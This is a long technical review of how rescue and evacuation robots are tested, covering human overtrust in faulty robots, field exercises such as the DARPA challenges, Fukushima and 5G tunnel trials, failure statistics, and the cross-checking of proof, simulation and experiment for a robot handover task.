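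*Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of helping a robot that already drives itself. With shared control, people nudged its planned path to the left or right. With switching control, they took over the steering completely and then gave it back. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and guided a simulated robot through a forest, around pools of toxic waste that the robot could not detect. Their commands took effect after 1 second. In a second experiment, participants also had to report any animals they saw. Each experiment had 20 participants.

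Shared control and switching performed almost identically. The average trip took 283 seconds with shared control and 287 with switching in the first experiment, and 324 and 335 in the second. Participants rated the workload about the same and were evenly split over which method they preferred. The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations fit the data. For most measures, the data were about five times as likely if the methods were equally good as if they differed. This is much better evidence of "no difference" than a non-significant result alone.

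These results are consistent with the mock search, which compared a robot that often drives itself with one that never does. Together they suggest that most of the benefit comes from letting the robot drive itself, and that how people correct it matters less.

Neither study shows that shared control helps people find more casualties. The mock search ended only when participants had found every marker, and Kalliokoski and colleagues do not report how many animals people spotted or missed. A driver with free hands might look around more carefully or might pay less attention. To find out, researchers could hide a known number of dummies and count how many of them participants miss under each kind of control.

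### Following a faulty robot in an emergency

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a test of whether people would follow a robot out of a building after seeing it make mistakes. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot". It led volunteers, mostly students, to a meeting room. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The team then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in through.

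In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues report that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it go wrong. The team also tested other volunteers with more obvious failures, in which the robot appeared to break down or pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. Of all 42 people, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit, according to R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016).

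All 13 people who had seen the robot make mistakes still followed it, but this result is compatible with a true rate as low as 79 per cent. It is also unclear why they followed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists explanations that the researchers raised. The volunteers may have realised there was no real fire, wanted to be polite or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. None of these explanations would mean that people trust a faulty robot with their lives.

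Later on-screen experiments gave very different results. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes one that varied whether the robot had made a mistake and whether a crowd was running the other way. The experiment also compared a robot that led people all the way out with a series of robots that each pointed to the next. The table shows how many people followed.

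| Situation | One robot leads | Robots point the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd runs the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd runs the other way | under 12% | 3% |

For the robot that leads, a mistake alone reduces following to 80 per cent of its original level, and a crowd alone reduces it to 60 per cent. An engineer could easily multiply the two effects and predict that 36 per cent of people would follow when both are present, which is three times the highest figure consistent with the experiment. The two effects reinforce each other, so a model needs data from cases where both are present. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) also reports that most people in a simulated evacuation followed the crowd instead of the robot.

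Wagner, who worked on the 2016 experiment, writes that attempts to confirm such on-screen results with physical robots have had mixed success. He also cites another group's evacuation exercise, in which a physical robot influenced only about 12 per cent of the evacuees. The exercises differed in the building, the robot and the number of people present, so it is unclear which of these caused the different results.

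Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, designed a virtual-reality experiment that deals with some of the objections. A robot first makes two obvious navigation mistakes on a tour of a university building, and then a simulated shooting begins. Participants know in advance that they may leave the robot and use any exit they see. In a comparison group, the robot switches itself off when the shooting starts, to show what people do without its advice. The researchers report that people took the crisis seriously and behaved much as in earlier physical studies, but they give no figures.

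People can also misplace trust in robots on tasks other than finding an exit. UC Merced's *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024) reports an experiment with simulated life-or-death decisions, in which about two-thirds of people changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them. The robot's advice was random, and the researchers had warned participants that it might be wrong. A supervisor's approval may therefore be a weaker safeguard than it appears if the robot gives its recommendation first. One precaution is to have the supervisor record a judgement before seeing the robot's.

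### Limits of studies with volunteers

Students and university staff made up much of the sample in these experiments. Firefighters train for smoke and noise and are used to a chain of command. They might abandon a faulty robot sooner than a student would, or trust it longer because their own service issued it. The existing results don't show which is more likely.

Kalliokoski and colleagues excluded 12 of their 52 recruits because those 12 could not complete both tasks without taking off the headset. A rescue service using the same headset would have to check whether its operators could tolerate it.

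Mistakes in these experiments had few consequences. A participant who misjudged a tunnel left a simulated robot stuck, but no one needed rescuing. Wagner points out that people could panic and get hurt in a convincing staged emergency, while an unconvincing one produces doubtful data. At a university, word that the fire is fake can spread quickly, so researchers may have to finish the whole experiment within a few days. Virtual reality makes it safer to stage a frightening scene, but people still know they are wearing a headset. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) adds that the physical experiments did not establish how the type of emergency, the robot's appearance or people's attitudes to automation affect their decisions.

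### From an experiment to a model

Engineers who put these results into a model should use ranges. In the sample-handling experiment, 13 successes in 20 trials give a success rate of 65 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 41 to 85 per cent. If a mission allows one retry and the two attempts are independent, a rate of 65 per cent per attempt gives the mission an 88 per cent chance of success, but the ends of the interval give 65 and 98 per cent. The experiment therefore does not show whether the design is good enough for a mission that needs a 90 per cent chance of success.

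A model of human supervisors should represent differences between people separately from variation in one person's responses. Suppose one supervisor in ten always responds too late to alarms and the other nine never do, so that 10 per cent of responses are late. If the model draws a new response at random for each alarm, the probability of three late responses in a row is 1 in 1,000. The true probability is 1 in 10, because the same supervisor responds to all three alarms. Each simulated mission should therefore start with a randomly chosen supervisor, whose characteristics stay the same until the mission ends.

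Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, used video of 14 people following a robot to build a model that predicts where an evacuee will move next. They tested it by cross-validation, which means fitting the model to part of the data, checking it against the rest and repeating this with different parts. Such a test shows how well a model predicts the movement of new people only if all the data from each person is in the same part. Otherwise the model may do well because it has already learned how that person walks. Even with the data split this way, the test can't show how children or wheelchair users would move if none took part.

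In the evacuation experiments, the share of people who followed a robot ranged from 2 to 100 per cent, which is too wide a range for any single value to be useful. Engineers can instead check a design at both extremes. If everyone follows the robot, the exit it chooses must be safe and wide enough for all of them. If nobody does, the signs and alarms must still get people out, and the robot must not block the corridor.

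## Field exercises and records of real disasters

Staged tests and records of real disasters reflect emergency conditions better than laboratory studies, where volunteers know that a researcher will step in if the robot gets stuck. In staged tests, such as exercises and contests, an organiser hides the casualties, lays out the rubble and sometimes cuts the radio. Records of real disasters describe what happened when a crew used a robot there.

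The organiser of a staged test knows how many casualties are at the site, so if there are 54 and the robots find 40, they missed 14. After a real earthquake, nobody may ever find out how many people a drone flew over without detecting them. A staged test also has a known number of attempts, so the organiser can calculate a success rate, but only for conditions they thought of and could create safely. Records of actual use include conditions that nobody planned, such as the corrosive air at the German chemical plant. They can prove that a kind of failure happens, but they seldom show how often, because few services log every mission.

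### A nuclear exercise with trainee operators

KHG, the German nuclear industry's emergency service, sends robots to places that are too radioactive for people. In *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response*, Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues (2022) describe a five-day KHG exercise in which they trained as operators. All of KHG's robots are teleoperated, some by cable. A heavy tracked robot can carry a radio relay into a building to extend the range of the others.

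In the main mission, the operator drove a robot to a mock-up room, hooked a wire loop over the door handle, and had to reverse the robot while moving its arm to open the door. Inside, the operator had to find an object the size of an AA battery, put it in a shielded container and leave the same way. A small camera robot followed to provide an outside view. The mission took about 65 minutes on average, and operators made many unnecessary movements under stress. In a warm-up task, they had struggled with poor light, narrow camera views and lagging video.

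Two of the three trainees needed help from a team member, who was standing near the robot for safety reasons and guided them until the robot was out. In a real accident nobody could have stood there, so the crew might have had to abandon the robot, possibly in the path of the next one. Three trainees are too few to show how common this problem is, since two out of three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9 to 99 per cent.

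Chiou and colleagues conclude that the demands on the operator's attention limited performance most. They based this conclusion on notes, photos and informal conversations, because formal data collection would have interfered with the exercise. They recommend adding autonomous functions gradually and letting the operator choose how much the robot does by itself. However, they found that emergency services are wary of new technology that nobody has systematically evaluated. An exercise with purely teleoperated robots cannot provide that evaluation, which would require repeating the mission with and without the new functions.

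### 5G above ground and in a tunnel

The University of Málaga has hosted disaster exercises since 2006, each with about 200 participants. *Strengthening Multi-Robot Systems for SAR* (Bravo-Arrabal, Vázquez-Martín and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team's robots took part. In one simulated earthquake, three ground robots and a drone worked with firefighters and a military emergency unit to evacuate casualties from crushed vehicles in a storm drain. The mission took 74 minutes, and the responders were satisfied with it.

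In another exercise, a responder used a smartphone to request a vehicle that can carry two stretchers. The control centre calculated a route and sent it to the vehicle. In the first trial, a person had to drive the vehicle along the evacuation route because it drove too slowly on its own. In a later trial, it drove itself. The team ran each of these exercises only once, so the exercises show that the evacuation can work but not how reliably.

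The robots used a private 5G network. One of them sent map data at about 53 megabits per second, and delays stayed below 19 milliseconds. When a robot entered an area without coverage, the coordinator lost its camera picture, and a soldier had to press a "follow me" button on the front of the robot. The button works without radio, but only if someone is already where the robot is needed.

*An Internet of Robotics Things Platform for Connecting Agents in Disaster Scenarios* (Bravo Arrabal, 2025) describes a test the group ran in June 2023 in two parallel concrete tunnels 184 metres long. The test compared a commercial 5G network with a Wi-Fi mesh, in which routers pass on each other's messages. Two mesh routers stood at the entrance, a parked robot outside carried the third, and another robot carried the fourth into the tunnel along with a 5G router. Two people walked through the tunnels with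 phones that streamed video over the mesh. The control centre sent each phone and the 5G router about one test message a second and timed the replies. The table shows the share of messages that got no reply and the average reply time for the rest.

| Time | First phone (mesh) | Second phone (mesh) | Robot's 5G router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 13:40 | 7%, 0.15 s | 3%, 0.13 s | 62%, 3.2 s |
| 13:40–13:44 | 1%, 0.16 s | 1%, 0.17 s | 86%, 23.8 s |
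| 13:44–13:50 | 10%, 0.46 s | 2%, 0.33 s | 70%, 12.2 s |
| 13:50–13:55 | 4%, 0.13 s | 2%, 0.12 s | 31%, 4.6 s |

Over the whole exercise, 63 per cent of the messages to the 5G router got no reply, compared with 4 per cent for the two phones. The slowest reply from the 5G router took 48 seconds.

The mesh clearly did better, but not as well as Bravo Arrabal claims in the thesis. He writes that its latency stayed below 200 milliseconds throughout, but in the third period, when a concrete wall separated the phones from the robot carrying the mesh router, the averages were 457 and 334 milliseconds and one reply took more than 10 seconds. He also credits this robot with reducing the delay. After it reached the middle of the tunnel, fewer messages were lost, but the average delay rose slightly. The two people had also moved and changed their video resolution, so the robot's effect cannot be isolated.

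These figures matter for a lost-link rule that restarts its five-second count at every message. Even in the worst period, at least 14 per cent of messages reached the router. At that rate, if losses were independent, about half of all five-second intervals would contain a message, possibly one many seconds old. The Málaga team did not test such a rule, because a person near the robot was driving it over a separate short-range radio.

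### What a tenth of a second costs

A delay of 19 milliseconds is short enough for most tasks but not all. Patchou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Robots on the Edge*, tested two rescue tasks in a laboratory at TU Dortmund University. In the first, 25 people wearing headsets used hand gestures to make a robot arm plug a leaking canister. An extra 100 milliseconds of delay increased the average time by about half, or nearly a minute, and quadrupled the failure rate. An extra 50 milliseconds had less effect.

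The main camera already had a delay of 230 milliseconds, so the operators were seeing images at least a third of a second old when their performance got much worse. The increase in failures is also uncertain, because with 25 people, quadrupling could mean a rise from one failure to four, which could easily be due to chance.

In the second task, a program watched for a falling rod and told the robot to catch it. The rod fell 1.9 metres in 0.62 seconds. After subtracting the time the camera, software and gripper needed, the researchers calculated that about 80 milliseconds remained for the radio. In practice, the robot caught the rod reliably only with delays below 10 milliseconds, and it began to catch the rod late at 20 milliseconds. One reason is that the camera and the arm take longer on some attempts than on others, which a calculation based on typical times doesn't account for.

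Patchou and colleagues also found that a robot's response time depends on which computer runs each program. With only 5 milliseconds of network delay, opening and closing the gripper took 444 milliseconds when the robot's driver ran on a remote server and 374 when it ran on the robot. They suspect that the driver and the robot exchange several messages for each command, so each command incurs the network delay several times. A requirement that limits only the network delay would not account for where the driver runs.

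### Contests that restrict the link

DARPA has deliberately made communication difficult in some of its contests. In the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge final, robots had an hour to complete eight tasks, such as opening a door, turning a valve and crossing rubble. While a robot was indoors, its crew had a constant link of only 9,600 bits per second. A much faster link worked for a second at a time, with gaps of up to 30 seconds. A 330-kilobyte image would take more than four and a half minutes to arrive over the slow link, so crews had to send brief commands and let the robot carry them out.

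Three of the 23 robots completed all eight tasks. Atkeson and colleagues collected the teams' accounts in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* and concluded that operator errors threatened performance more than any single technical weakness. The KHG trainees reached a similar conclusion with very different robots. Both groups relied on the memory of people who had been under pressure, and a crew may find it easier to remember pressing the wrong button than to trace a software fault.

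In the Subterranean Challenge, the tunnels themselves blocked radio signals. Each team in the 2021 final had an hour to find 40 objects, including phones, backpacks and dummies of survivors, and report their positions to within 5 metres. One person supervised all of a team's robots, and many robots dropped radio relays as they went. The two best teams each scored 23 of the 40. Because DARPA had placed the objects, it knew that each of these teams had failed to score 17, a number that no record of a real search could have shown. But the score does not show whether a robot failed to see an object, never reached it or could not send its report.

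The DARPA Triage Challenge tests whether robots can find casualties and assess their injuries. The 2026 final took place in November (DARPA, *Three Years, Three Events*) at Disaster City, a training ground in Texas. According to Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, it simulated a tornado that had hit an open-air market and left 54 casualties, some in collapsed buildings or basements, some in cars, and some walking around asking for help. RoboScout, a University of Maryland team with custom-built drones and three four-legged robots, won the $1.5 million prize.

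DARPA's new scoring for the final helps to diagnose failures. Its *systems competition* page for 2026 describes four separately scored steps: finding casualties, making a quick assessment, examining injuries in detail and measuring vital signs. A robot that finds half of the casualties and assesses 80 per cent of them correctly has correctly assessed 40 per cent of all casualties. A robot that finds 80 per cent and assesses half of them correctly gets the same overall result, but its engineers need to improve assessment rather than finding. In a further exercise, the robots worked with medics and the teams received a score for the combined performance.

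The 2025 results show how much a ranking can depend on the scenario. DARPA's *systems competition* page for that year lists the scores, which count correctly identified injury components and subtract penalties for wrong answers. The winning team, DART, scored 728. DARPA's *Advancing the Future of Triage* shows that 536 of those points came from a scenario with a C-130 transport plane and only 192 from one at night. Three other teams did better at night, including UAS-DTU, which had scored only 109 in the plane scenario. Among the seven teams with a score listed for both scenarios, the rank correlation is about 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship, so a fire brigade choosing a robot for night searches would have learned little from the plane scenario.

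### Standard tests

Contest courses change from year to year, so scores from different years are hard to compare. The US standards institute NIST and the standards organisation ASTM International have therefore developed response-robot tests that anyone can build and repeat.

To measure radio range, the crew moves the robot away from the operator along an open, straight course. At set distances, the operator has to steer it around a marked path and read small symbols through its camera. The range is the greatest distance at which the operator can do both, so the test checks both the commands sent to the robot and the video it sends back. A second test puts an obstacle between the robot and the operator.

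Other tests use ramps, steps and gaps of fixed sizes, with the operator out of sight and earshot of the robot. They can also measure the operator's skill. If an expert completes 20 laps of a course in ten minutes and a trainee completes 12 with the same robot, the trainee scores 60 per cent. A service can use such scores to tell whether a poor result is due to the robot or to an untrained crew, which was not possible in the KHG exercise.

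A common target in these tests is to show a success rate of at least 80 per cent with 80 per cent confidence. A robot meets this target if it fails no more than three of 30 attempts, because a robot that succeeds only 80 per cent of the time would do that well in 12 per cent of such tests. The target is modest for a mission with several obstacles in a row.

Standard tests allow fair comparisons between robots, but a range measured on open ground does not predict the range in a particular building. At the chemical plant, the team needed two rooftop relays to drive a robot just over 200 metres away. If one robot has twice the range of another in the open, it will probably also do better in a concrete stairwell, but a crew still has to measure its range there.

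### Cables and robots lost at Fukushima

After the nuclear accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, robots went into reactor buildings that were too radioactive for people. *Emergency Response to the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plants using Mobile Rescue Robots* (2013) describes how Nagatani and colleagues prepared one of them, a tracked robot called Quince. They could not test its radio at the damaged plant, so they tested it at a similar plant at Hamaoka. They found that radio would not be reliable inside a reactor building and fitted a communication cable.

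The cable solved the radio problem, but it could fail too. In October 2011, it failed while Quince was returning from a survey of the Unit 2 building, and the crew lost contact with the robot on the third floor. A lost radio link can recover when a robot moves a few metres, but a robot with a broken cable and no other link stays out of contact. Quince could not drive back by itself, so its operators had to leave it there.

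Later robots at the plant also depended on cables. After two of them got stuck, the plant's operator, TEPCO, cut their cables and left them behind, one in Unit 1 in April 2015 and the other in Unit 2 in February 2017. In both cases the link still worked but the robot could not move. In August 2024, TEPCO stopped its first attempt to retrieve melted fuel because workers had mixed up the order of the pipes that push the retrieval device. The device brought out a small sample that November.

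These accounts are unusually detailed because the accident drew worldwide attention and TEPCO had to explain each setback. Chiou and colleagues note that detailed reports of robots responding to nuclear disasters come mainly from Fukushima. Because these accounts cover one plant and a small number of crews, they can't support a general failure rate. They do provide good cases for fault injection, such as cutting the robot's cable on the way back, jamming a track halfway along the route or blocking the only exit.

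### Counting failures

*How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combines ten studies of ground robots used in search and rescue or by the military, including the response to the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center. The robots ran for an average of 6 to 20 hours between failures. In one study, robots failed 35 times in 32 days. The main cause of failure varied between studies. In one, half of the failures came from the parts that move the robot or its tools, while in another, 54 per cent came from the control system. Short radio range and too little capacity for video were also common causes.

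If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance of getting through *t* hours without one is e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average time between failures. For a 65-minute mission like the one at KHG, that chance is between 83 and 95 per cent. If the mission also needs a camera robot of similar reliability, the chance that both keep working is between 70 and 90 per cent. Robots have probably become more reliable since 2005, so these figures are more useful as a warning against assuming perfect hardware than as a forecast.

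One of the best records of drone use in a disaster comes from Hurricane Ian, which hit Florida in 2022. *Quantitative Data Analysis* (Manzini, Murphy and Merrick, 2023) reports 281 flights on 44 missions with ten models of drone, and documents both human and technical failures. Wireless data capacity remained a limitation, and the lack of central control over crewed and uncrewed aircraft caused friction.

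This record includes the number of flights, so the 3/*n* rule for failure-free missions applies. A failure that never occurred in the 281 flights probably has a true rate below about 1.1 per cent. The real upper limit is higher because the same crews and drones flew many times in the same weather. The failure rate also depends on whether a report counts flights or missions. With an average of 6.4 flights per mission, a failure that affects 2 per cent of flights would affect about 12 per cent of missions.

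### Robots and drones at work in 2026

After a typhoon flooded parts of Guangxi in southern China in July 2026, the government sent two large Wing Loong drones to restore mobile phone coverage around Hengzhou. According to China Daily's *Unmanned emergency solutions save lives* (2026), more than 180 users connected through them. Volunteers used dozens of DJI drones to bring food and medicine to cut-off villages, and robotic boats replaced rescuers in dangerous water.

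People depended on these drones for their connection, so a drone that turned back early would also have cut off its users. The count of users shows that the network worked, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of flights and the number of people who tried to connect. None of these jobs requires much autonomy, since a drone can circle over a village or deliver a parcel on a route that a person has chosen, with an autopilot to keep it steady.

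Drones are also routine at wildfires in the United States. Federal agencies use them to map fires, find hot spots and light controlled burns (Hossain, 2026, *Drones Are Already on the Front Lines of Wildfire Response*). Researchers are still testing ground robots on rough terrain.

Autonomous firefighting is at an earlier stage. *Fire departments are testing autonomous drones that fight wildfires* (TechSpot, 2026) describes a California company that has begun demonstrating drones that firefighters direct but do not fly by hand. In Aspen, Colorado, crews are training to pilot large drones that drop fire-suppressing foam with some help from AI. *Testing the new generation of AI-enabled fire-extinguishing drones* (Zander, 2026) reports that nobody yet knows how effective they are.

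The most autonomous systems appear in contests. XPRIZE (2026) ran an $11 million wildfire competition with a track for autonomous response. *Award for Bristol drones that target wildfires with autonomous response* (Attwood, 2026) reports that a drone swarm from the University of Bristol won $500,000 in the competition. An organiser can clear the airspace and keep people away from a contest fire, but at a real wildfire the drones would fly near helicopters and fire crews, and smoke could hide both.

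### How field failures differ from laboratory ones

Laboratory studies usually model a bad link as a constant delay of up to a second or as a fixed share of lost messages. The robot's 5G router in the Málaga tunnel had far worse delays and losses, and had them at the same time. Average reply times rose from 3 to 24 seconds and fell back to 5 within about 15 minutes. The laboratory thresholds are useful for a good private network, such as the one in Málaga's open-air exercises, but in the tunnel they would only rule out driving a robot over that link. Engineers would learn more from replaying the recorded losses and delays in a simulator, as long as the simulated robot follows the same route.

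Many field failures do not involve the communication link. Robots get stuck, tracks jam, doors open the wrong way and landings are too narrow. A model cannot represent these failures if it assumes that the robot always moves when commanded. Adding a "stuck" state that the robot can enter at any moment would at least force engineers to decide what happens next. For example, a stuck robot could not obey a lost-link rule that requires it to return, so the rule would need an alternative for a robot that can still communicate but cannot move.

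The tasks also differed in length. The KHG trainees worked for about an hour and grew increasingly tired, while the delivery-drone experiment that tested live predictions lasted six minutes per person. An operator who copes well for six minutes may not cope well for an hour. Researchers could test this by giving volunteers the same short task before and after an hour of driving.

Some failures that matter in proofs, such as two robots entering a weak stairwell together or a robot and its operator each believing that it has control, rarely appear in field records. Crews at real disasters have mostly driven one robot at a time by hand, which gives these failures little chance to occur, so their rarity does not show that they are unlikely. Field records can show how teleoperated robots fail, but they contain too few autonomous missions to show whether autonomy would make disaster response safer.

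### Which missions get reported

After DART won the 2025 triage event, its developer, the research organisation Battelle, announced that the technology could find and assess casualties faster and more accurately "day or night". DARPA's scores confirm that DART won overall, but it came fourth in the night scenario. Someone who read only the announcement would not know this, and most robots have no independent organiser who publishes both overall and night scores.

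Selective reporting can distort a success rate considerably. Suppose robots succeed in 70 of 100 missions, and crews publish accounts of 80 per cent of the successes but only 20 per cent of the failures. Readers would find 56 successes and 6 failures, an apparent success rate of 90 per cent. If nobody knows how many missions took place, readers cannot detect the error from the published accounts. Official accident reports, like the incident collections behind the drone simulator described earlier, overrepresent failures instead.

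Records can also omit a crew's decision not to use a robot. At the chemical plant, the team removed the module with the autonomous functions before the mission. A count of software failures would include none from that day, even though the software was unavailable when they might have used it. Similarly, when pilots choose not to fly their drones in strong wind, the drones look more reliable in wind than they are.

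An emergency service could correct much of this by logging each request for a robot before anyone decides whether to send it. The log should include the missions the crew declined and why, as well as the flights, the link losses and the times when a person had to step in. If a service received 100 requests, sent a robot to 60 and succeeded in 54, the robot would have succeeded in 90 per cent of missions but only 54 per cent of requests. A commander deciding whether to rely on the robot in the next emergency needs both figures.

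## Where proof, simulation and experiment agree or clash

Mission logs show how often a robot succeeded, but seldom what would happen if engineers changed its gripper or radio. A model or simulation can predict that if it matches the real robot. To check this, engineers can test the same requirement with a model, a simulation and real trials. If the results differ, at least one of the three contains a mistake.

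Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, applied proof, simulation and experiment to BERT 2, a humanoid robot that hands a person the legs of a table they are assembling. The person starts the robot, which picks up a leg, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person then looks at the leg and pulls gently. A motion-tracking system determines whether the person is looking at the leg and has a hand on it, and the robot's finger positions show whether anyone is pulling. The robot should let go only if all three checks succeed.

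The researchers set a target of 95 per cent successful handovers for a factory and 60 per cent for a research prototype. They started with the methods that needed the fewest resources and ran the trials with people last.

### Three different answers

In the first model, for the probabilistic model checker PRISM, the researchers used no measurements and assumed that each sensor was right 95 per cent of the time and that the person did everything correctly. PRISM calculated a success rate of 99.9995 per cent. The modelled robot kept taking new readings for up to 100 seconds and failed only if the three sensors never agreed in that time.

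The simulation ran the robot's real control code and completed 80 of 100 handovers. The leg sometimes slipped out of the gripper, which nobody had thought to include in the model. The original checker would have missed this too, because it started only after the sensors confirmed the person was ready. The researchers rewrote it to start when the robot grasps the leg.

To measure how often the real gripper slipped, the researchers had the robot pick up and carry a leg 100 times with nobody receiving it. It failed three times. Ten volunteers then trained until they had completed three handovers in a row, and each attempted ten more. They completed 88 of the 100. In the other 12, the robot lost its grip twice, the pressure check missed a pull seven times, and the tracking system failed to detect that the person's hand was on the leg three times.

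The simulation's 80 per cent was closer to this result than the model's 100, but partly by luck, because two mistakes in the simulation partly cancelled out. The simulated gripper was far too slippery, while the simulated sensors had none of the errors that caused ten of the twelve real failures.

### Correcting the simulation and the model

The researchers replaced the simulator's default values for weights, materials and joint limits with realistic ones. They made the tracking system misplace the leg in 3.1 per cent of readings. Because the missed pulls had all been gentle, they also lowered the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1, a value they found by trial and error. The tuned simulation completed 439 of 500 handovers, or 87.8 per cent.

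One of those 500 runs exposed a new fault. The control program could not connect to the motion-planning program in time and crashed because it had no code to handle that error. A fault that occurs once in 500 handovers has an 82 per cent chance of not occurring in 100, so the trials with people would probably have missed it. The load on the simulation computer may have caused the crash, in which case it might never happen on the real robot. Webster and colleagues added the fault to the model as a precaution, at a rate of 0.2 per cent.

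The model's result stayed at almost 100 per cent even after the researchers entered the measured sensor errors, so it needed a more fundamental correction. The pressure check had missed the pull in 7 of the 98 handovers that reached that stage, or 7.1 per cent, but the model applied this rate to each reading separately. If readings fail independently, three in a row fail only about once in 2,700 attempts. But someone who is pulling too gently at one reading is probably still doing so at the next. The same mistake would treat three radio messages sent during one outage as three independent chances to get through.

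The researchers therefore gave each sensor a single result per handover, and the calculated success rate fell to 90.0 per cent. Adding the 2 per cent of grip failures reduced it to 88.2, and adding the crash reduced it to 88.0:

`(1 − 7/98) × (1 − 3/98) × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880`

### How much the match proves

The final figures were 88.0 per cent from the model, 87.8 from the simulation and 88.0 from the trials. Webster and colleagues conclude that this agreement gives more confidence than any one method could. But every number in the formula except the crash rate comes from the trials, so the model could hardly have given a different answer. The exact match is also a coincidence, since the last 0.2 points come from a crash that did not happen in the trials.

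This is calibration: adjusting a model until it reproduces known results. It helped here because looking for the causes of the disagreements exposed the slipping leg, the repeated readings and the crash. It also showed that the failures in the model are enough to account for the success rate. Independent confirmation would require the model to predict results that nobody had used to build it.

The published scores allow a small test of this kind. If the formula uses only the first five volunteers' failures, it predicts a success rate of 86 per cent for the other five. They completed 45 of 50 handovers (90 per cent), which is consistent with the prediction, but 50 handovers are too few for a demanding test. If a model predicted 90 per cent and the true rate were 80 per cent, a standard test would detect the error only 56 per cent of the time with 50 trials and 81 per cent of the time with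 100.

The robot succeeded in 88 of 100 handovers in the trials, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 80 to 93 per cent. That range is above the 60 per cent target and below the 95 per cent factory target. However, the interval assumes that the handovers were independent, and one volunteer had four of the twelve failures while four volunteers had none. Using one score per person widens the interval to about 78 to 98 per cent, which includes 95. The robot probably misses the factory target, but ten people, eight of them with a background in robotics, are too few to be sure.

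The calibrated model is more useful for choosing what to improve. The tracking system lost the leg only briefly, so a second reading might correct most of those errors, but eliminating all of them would raise the success rate only to 91 per cent. A robot that detected every gentle pull, or asked the person to pull harder, would reach 94.8 per cent. Getting clearly above 95 per cent would take both changes.

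### Requirements that one method could not test

Webster and colleagues also checked other requirements, without trying to make the three methods agree. The table shows the probability calculated for the model and the number of passes in simulation and experiment.

| Requirement | Model | Simulation | Trials with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the leg if the person is ready | 88.0% | 446 of 446 | 88 of 98 |
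| Keep hold of it if the person is not ready | 100% | 53 of 53 | never arose |
| Always release, refuse or time out | 99.8% | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
| Do not close the hand when a person is too close | not modelled | 500 of 500 | 25 of 25 |
| Start at restricted speed | not modelled | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |
| Move the hand slowly within 10 cm of a person | not modelled | never arose | 90 of 90 |

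The robot started too fast in 20 of 98 trials and 63 of 500 simulations. The model could not have shown this because it contained no speeds or distances. The simulation could not test the 10-centimetre rule because the simulated person never came that close, although real people did. In the trials, the checks on speed and distance relied on the robot's own sensors, so a faulty sensor could have given both the robot and the checks wrong readings.

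The rule about a person who is not ready scored perfectly in both the trials and the simulation, but those scores rest on very little evidence. Every volunteer in the trials was ready every time, so the trials never tested the rule. The simulation counted a person as ready when the sensors reported them as ready. The simulated people were actually always ready, so all 53 "not ready" cases came from sensor errors (32 missed pulls and 21 misplaced hands) and show only that the code responds correctly to sensor readings.

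The researchers set the model's chance of a sensor wrongly reporting readiness to zero because no such error had occurred in the trials, but none could have occurred, since nobody was unready. With the first model's 5 per cent error rate, the robot would have had a 5 per cent chance at each reading of letting go while a person was looking at the leg and touching it but not yet pulling. Earlier simulations by Araiza-Illan and colleagues did expose two breaches of a rule that the robot should let go only when the person is ready. To test the rule on the real robot, researchers could ask volunteers to look away or loosen their grip at random moments.

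### Agreement on a breach but not on its size

*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee et al., 2024) makes a similar comparison using five robots that fetch items in a cloakroom and must stay out of a zone in front of the fire exit. The robots broke this rule in a formal model, a simple simulator, a detailed simulator and physical experiments.

In 200-second trials, a real robot was in the forbidden zone for 73 seconds on average, compared with 46 in the detailed simulation. More than one robot was in the surrounding buffer zone for 44 seconds in reality and 11 in simulation. The robots wander at random and there were only five real trials, so chance may explain part of the gap. But if the rule had allowed up to 30 seconds in the buffer zone, the robots would have passed in simulation and failed in the real cloakroom. Methods can agree more easily on a rule that forbids any entry,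 because a single entry of any length breaks it.

The formal model adds less confirmation than it seems to, because Abeywickrama and colleagues built it from the simulators' data and it would reproduce any errors in the simulators.

### Monitoring what a proof assumes

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) notes that a proof "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic". Engineers can partly make up for this by monitoring the proof's assumptions while the robot works.

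Suppose a proof assumes, as in the earlier braking example, that a robot moving at 2 metres per second can stop within 1 metre. On a wet floor, it might need 1.7 metres. A monitor that compared expected and actual braking could lower the speed limit to 1.5 metres per second, so that the robot could again stop within 1 metre. The monitor can measure the brakes only when the robot uses them, so a short braking test at the start of a mission would be better than discovering the problem during an emergency stop.

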